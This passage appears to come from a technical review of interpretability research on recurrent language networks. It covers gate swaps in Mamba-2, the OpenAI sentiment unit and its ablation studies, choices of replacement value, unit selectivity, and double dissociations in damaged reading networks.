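The usual explanation for poor retrieval in Mamba, which resembles the number-unit account, is that the state has limited capacity and new material overwrites old. Yarden and colleagues tested this with a task that needs very little capacity. The prompt names a person, then gives a phone book, then asks for that person's number. Because the name comes first, the model could ignore every other entry and store only ten digits.

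Two Mamba-2 models, with 8 billion and 7.3 billion parameters, still became less accurate as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books, even though the prompt had already named the person. Limited capacity cannot explain this improvement, since the model has to store the same ten digits with or without the added word.

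The researchers then changed only the selection gates at those ten digits. Running the model on the unmarked phone book with these gates set to their values from the marked one raised accuracy almost to the marked level. The opposite swap lowered accuracy on the marked version to the unmarked level. Multiplying the gates by a large factor made accuracy almost perfect, and shrinking them reduced it to nearly zero.

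The swaps are a more informative test than multiplying the gates. To multiply the gates, the researcher must know which entry matters, much as the correction by Giulianelli and colleagues relied on the right answer. Multiplying shows that the state can hold the number and that the model can read it out, but the gates may never reach the enlarged values in normal use. The swapped values did arise in normal use, and the swaps worked in both directions.

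Probes suggested that the gates go wrong without the marker because they respond after much of the important storage has already happened. A classifier could tell the right entry from the others within one or two layers when the marker was present, but needed nearly ten when it was not. The gates took several more layers to reflect the same information. Swapping the gates in successively more layers showed that the early and middle layers accounted for most of the improvement. In some of these layers, the token's representation already distinguished the right entry, but the gates did not.

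This delay could affect agreement more in some sentences than in others. In "the keys to the cabinet", the words just before "cabinet" mark it as part of a prepositional phrase, so even a low layer might learn to keep its gate nearly shut there. In a nested sentence, the gates at the inner subject would have to reflect that an earlier subject still has no verb, which may take many layers to work out. One could test whether nested agreement fails because the state is full or because the gates respond too late by running the four constructions from the Italian study on a Mamba model and swapping the gates at the inner subject and the attractor.

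## The sentiment unit: when readability and damage disagree

In the agreement LSTM, plots and ablations identified the same two units, 776 and 988. The two methods give different results for the best-known single unit in a recurrent language network. That unit follows the tone of a product review so closely that the pattern is easy to see in a plot, yet a classifier can classify reviews almost as well without it.

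### A unit that follows the tone of a review

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with one layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next byte of text, usually a single character. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant that learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in their trials. To test what it had learned about sentiment, they ran labelled reviews through it, saved the cell values after the last character, applied tanh and trained a linear classifier on the results.

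The researchers trained the classifier with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that they noticed the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led them to one that tracked sentiment by itself.

A histogram of the unit's final values on IMDB film reviews had two peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. The researchers also coloured each character of six reviews by the unit's value, and the colour changed as the tone changed. They drew these six at random from 100 "high contrast" reviews, so the pattern may be less clear in ordinary reviews. They classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly with a single threshold on this unit, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

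They then fixed the unit at 1 or −1 and let the network write reviews. One sample with the unit at 1 began "Best hammock ever!", and one with the unit at −1 included "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative samples also contained praise, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The paper prints samples but does not report how many had the intended tone, or what happens when other units are fixed.

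Radford and colleagues concluded that this one unit represented almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained. But the gap of 0.58 points shows only that the other units add little to what this unit provides. They may contain nothing about sentiment, or they may contain the same information as this unit.

The L1 penalty makes duplicates easy to overlook. If one unit has the value s and another has 0.9s, the classifier can obtain s with a weight of 1 on the first unit or 1.11 on the second. The penalty is smaller for the first, so training gives the second unit a weight of zero, although it contains the same information.

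### Removing the unit from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained new classifiers on the same network's cell values, with and without the sentiment unit. The table gives percentage accuracy on two sets of short film reviews (SST and MR), a set of customer reviews (CR) and the much longer IMDB reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
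|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 points. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, which would be two sentences on the standard test set of 1,821. That rise is too small to support Donnelly and Roegiest's inference that the unit can hinder the classifier.

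The last row also weakens the original claim. The unit alone came within a point of the full network on IMDB, the dataset Radford and colleagues used for their comparison, but was about three points behind on the others, which on SST means 39% more errors than the full network.

Donnelly and Roegiest next trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 units chosen at random. Most of them did better than the sentiment unit alone. This sounds damning, but a hundred weak units can easily match a strong one. If a unit's values for positive and negative reviews form two bell curves whose centres are d standard deviations apart, the best threshold gives

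accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Combining n such units with independent errors increases the separation to d√n. The sentiment unit's 88.5% on SST corresponds to a d of about 2.4. A hundred units can match it if each has a d of 0.24, and a unit like that is right only 55% of the time by itself. Real units share some of their errors, so each would have to do somewhat better.

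The random sets therefore show that information about sentiment is spread widely through the network. They don't show that the sentiment unit is ordinary, which would require comparing it with other single units. Donnelly and Roegiest made this comparison too, and found that some units rivalled the sentiment unit while many were poor predictors. They also trained a new copy of the network, which developed a strongly predictive unit with the opposite sign. Such a unit is therefore a regular product of this kind of training.

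### What the classifier needs and what the network uses

Donnelly and Roegiest let the intact network finish reading, then deleted the sentiment unit from a table of saved values. Like Klubička and Kelleher's noise experiments, this tests what a classifier needs, but not what the network would do without the unit.

Deleting a unit from the saved values can have a different effect from silencing it while the network is reading, because units in a recurrent network affect one another at every step. Suppose a second unit copies the sentiment unit's previous value. If a researcher deletes the sentiment unit from the saved values, a classifier can use the copy and lose almost nothing, but if the unit is silenced during reading, the copy loses the information too. Some of the information that Donnelly and Roegiest found in the other 4,095 units could have come from the sentiment unit in this way.

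Radford and colleagues intervened on the running network, but they added a sentiment instead of removing one. Like the corrections by Giulianelli and colleagues, this shows that the unit can steer the output, but not how much the network normally relies on it. A direct test would hold the unit at a neutral value while the network reads real reviews and measure how much worse it predicts the next character, especially in words such as "love" and "waste". Neither paper reports such a test.

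A classifier has to judge the whole review, but the language model only has to predict what comes next, and the current tone may be more useful for that. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the final cell values fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. A classifier trained on each unit's average over the sentence stayed at about 89%. On the longer IMDB reviews, one extra word did little harm, but ten lowered the first classifier's accuracy to between 50% and 53%.

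This is a serious fault for the classifier, but a shift towards praise is sensible for a network that has to continue the text after "Wonderful". Removing the unit could therefore have a small effect on classification and a large effect on prediction.

### Redundant units

Duplicates can also mislead researchers who do silence units in a running network, as the ten short-range number units did. Suppose two units each add 1.0 to a read-out, which gives the right answer whenever the total is above 0.5. Removing either unit leaves a total of 1.0, so the answer is still right, but removing both makes the network fail every time.

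If the threshold is 1.5 instead, removing either unit makes the network fail. Each unit then seems responsible for all of the network's performance, and the two effects add up to 200%. So the effects of single ablations can't be treated as shares of a total.

Removing units in groups reveals duplicates, but nobody can try every group. The review network's 4,096 units form about 8.4 million pairs alone. Researchers therefore need other evidence to choose the groups, such as the output weights Lakretz and colleagues used. They can also rank the units and remove progressively more of them. Donnelly and Roegiest removed units from their SST classifier in order of weight, starting with the highest. The classifier still matched the sentiment unit's accuracy with about 100 units left, but its accuracy collapsed when they removed more.

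Even the usual comparison with random groups of the same size can mislead. Many units in a random group may hardly vary, so silencing them would do little harm, and the chosen units could seem important by comparison even if they had no special role. A stricter control would also match the groups for how much their units vary.

### What to put in a removed unit's place

A unit in a running network always has some value, so the researcher has to choose a replacement. Common choices are zero, the unit's average, and a resampled value, which is the unit's value on a randomly chosen other input. The table shows how often each replacement would equal the original value for three made-up units.

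| Normal values of the unit | Zero | Average | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on 90% of inputs, 5 on the rest | 90% | Never (0.5) | 82% |
| −1 on half of inputs, +1 on the rest | Never | Never (0) | 50% |
| 4 on half of inputs, 6 on the rest | Never | Never (5) | 50% |

Zero is a poor replacement value for the unit in the last row. Suppose the next layer subtracts 5 and uses the sign of the result. Normal values give −1 or +1, but zero gives −5, a very strong signal for one of the two answers. The researcher wanted to measure the effect of missing information, but would be measuring the effect of false information. Replacing the unit's value with its average gives 0, which favours neither answer.

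Like the sentiment unit, the unit in the middle row has two peaks. Its average falls between them, at a value the unit seldom has, so the rest of the network has had little training in responding to it. A resampled value is always one the unit normally takes, although it may be inconsistent with the values of other units. It is also wrong only half of the time, so if the network relied on this unit alone, resampling would reduce its accuracy to 50%, while values taken from inputs with the opposite property would reduce it to zero.

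Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared setting units to zero with setting them to their average in networks that classify small photographs. As they removed more units, the average did significantly more damage than zero did. This may be because units in these networks cannot be negative, and zero is usually the correct value for a unit that responds to a feature most photographs lack (see the first row of the table). The average would falsely indicate a faint trace of the feature in every photograph. This explanation would not apply to an LSTM, whose units take both positive and negative values.

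The choice of replacement value still matters in recent recurrent models. In the phone-book experiments by Yarden and colleagues, artificially enlarged gate values raised Mamba-2's accuracy more than values taken from the marked phone book did. A conclusion that holds for one replacement value but not another may reflect the replacement more than the unit.

### Whether selective units matter more

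The sentiment unit attracted attention because it responds so differently to two classes of review. Morcos and colleagues tested whether units like this are more important to a network than units that are hard to interpret. They measured a unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for photographs of dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network did.

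They tested three image networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs and a 50-layer one for larger photographs. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, a grid of values showing where one feature appears in the image. In the digit network, selectivity and importance were almost uncorrelated (0.095). In the 11-layer network, more selective units tended to be less important (a correlation of −0.428), mostly because of the early layers. In the largest network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others.

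Redundancy could partly explain these results, since the researchers removed the units one at a time. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a later study in which removing single units confirmed the finding, but removing units cumulatively suggested that selectivity is beneficial. In an experiment reported in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training instead of removing units. They found that networks do not need to learn selective units, and that such units sometimes make them perform worse.

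An LSTM could still have selective units that are important. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes and point out that selectivity for features might behave differently. Recurrent networks may also differ from image networks. Radford and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's gates, which act on each unit separately, may encourage it to store a property in a single unit. The number units in the agreement LSTM were both selective and important, but researchers had to silence them to establish their importance, because it does not follow from selectivity.

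### Opposite deficits in a damaged reading network

Neuropsychologists debated similar inferences long before, because they too try to work out what a part does from what goes wrong without it. If a patient can walk but not run, that does not prove that the two abilities depend on different parts of the body, since a damaged knee affects running first. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, use this example to explain why researchers look for a double dissociation, in which one patient is much worse at task A and another is much worse at task B. One task being harder than the other cannot explain both patients, so researchers usually infer that the tasks depend on separate modules.

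In a well-known case from reading research, the patient PW read 67% of concrete words correctly but 13% of abstract ones, while another patient, CAV, read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, showed that damage to a single network could produce both patterns.

He and Tim Shallice had built the network earlier and described it in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (1991). It learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. Half the words were concrete and half abstract, in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". Each meaning was a pattern over 98 features. Concrete words had 18.2 features on average, and abstract words had 4.7. The letters were connected to the meaning through ten intermediate units. Another ten units, called clean-up units, received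 the meaning and fed back into it, which pulled a slightly wrong pattern towards the right one.

Removing connections from the letters to the intermediate units mainly impaired performance on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired performance on concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* attributes this to concrete words having more features, so that they make better use of the feedback and depend less on the direct route. Both kinds of word used both routes.

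Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts these results but objects to the phrase "without modularity". Because the two routes contribute differently to abstract and concrete words, he sees the disagreement as being about whether to call them modules. He seems right about the term, but labelling the routes "abstract words" and "concrete words" based on the effects of damage would still misdescribe what they do.

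Malharin and colleagues found that damage to the same set of connections could cause opposite deficits. Their network connected 51 letter units directly to 113 meaning features, which were also connected to one another. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, but at every level of damage some copies had the opposite deficit. Damage to the connections among the features almost always impaired concrete words more.

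Their criterion was lenient, though, because they counted a network if it did worse on one kind of word by any margin. Among 100 randomly damaged copies, some are likely to do worse on one kind and some on the other. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a related argument about a different network, in which the apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. A researcher who published only the most extreme case from each end would seem to have found two modules. Researchers can avoid this by repeating the random damage many times and reporting the whole distribution.

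Small networks exaggerate this scatter because each unit or connection contributes a large part of the total. Bullinaria reports that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as he and Nick Chater made their networks larger and more distributed. He expects a network with plenty of units to spread its information by itself. The agreement LSTM is a counterexample, because it was much larger and still depended heavily on two units.

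The amount of damage can also create a false double dissociation. Suppose accuracy on task A falls steadily as units are removed, while accuracy on task B holds steady until half are gone and then collapses. With 30% of the units removed, the scores might be 70% on A and 98% on B. With 70% removed, they might be 30% on A and 5% on B. Two patients with different amounts of damage to the same system would have opposite deficits. Removing units in small steps and plotting both curves would reveal this.

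### Two units with opposite effects

Silencing unit 776 harmed agreement with plural subjects, and silencing unit 988 harmed agreement with singular ones. This is a double dissociation within one network. A toy network shows how such a result could arise without each unit storing one grammatical number, though that is the obvious inference.

Suppose a positive score means a plural verb and a negative score means a singular one. Unit A adds 1 and unit B subtracts 1, whatever the sentence. Unit C adds 0.5 if the subject is plural and subtracts 0.5 if it is singular.

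| Units removed | Score, plural subject | Score, singular subject | Correct on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −0.5 | Both |
| A | −0.5 | −1.5 | Singular only |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | Plural only |
| C | 0 | 0 | Neither, except by guessing |
| A and B | 0.5 | −0.5 | Both |

A and B are constant biases that normally cancel out. Neither contains any information about the subject, and C stores the subject's number. Single ablations would nevertheless make A look like a plural unit and B like a singular unit. This is a realistic worry, because the agreement LSTM does have opposing biases towards singular and plural verbs.

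Removing both units exposes the mistake, because the network recovers completely. If the units stored the two numbers, removing both should harm both kinds of sentence. Removing the units gradually would also help. Multiplying A by 0.75 leaves the plural score at 0.25, and the answer changes only when A falls below half its normal value, at which point every plural sentence fails together. If a unit stores a value that varies between sentences, errors are more likely to appear gradually, starting with the sentences where the network was least certain.

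For units 776 and 988, the classifiers and gate plots exclude this explanation because they show that the units' values depend on the subject. Chater argues that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably uncover a system's structure, and that each case has to be judged alongside other evidence. For the number units, that other evidence supports inferring structure from the double dissociation.

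The account of the number units also predicted errors that nobody had yet measured, on the inner verbs of long nested sentences. This prediction tests the account more strictly than another drop in accuracy would, because many kinds of damage lower accuracy but few cause errors on one particular verb and not on the next one.

The sentiment unit has had no comparable test. If it carries the current tone, silencing it should affect predictions most where a review has a clear tone but the last few words are neutral, as in "I hated it. I bought it in May and it was". Silencing it should have little effect on spelling or on closing a bracket. If the other units carry enough of the same information, this pattern should not appear until the researcher silences them too.
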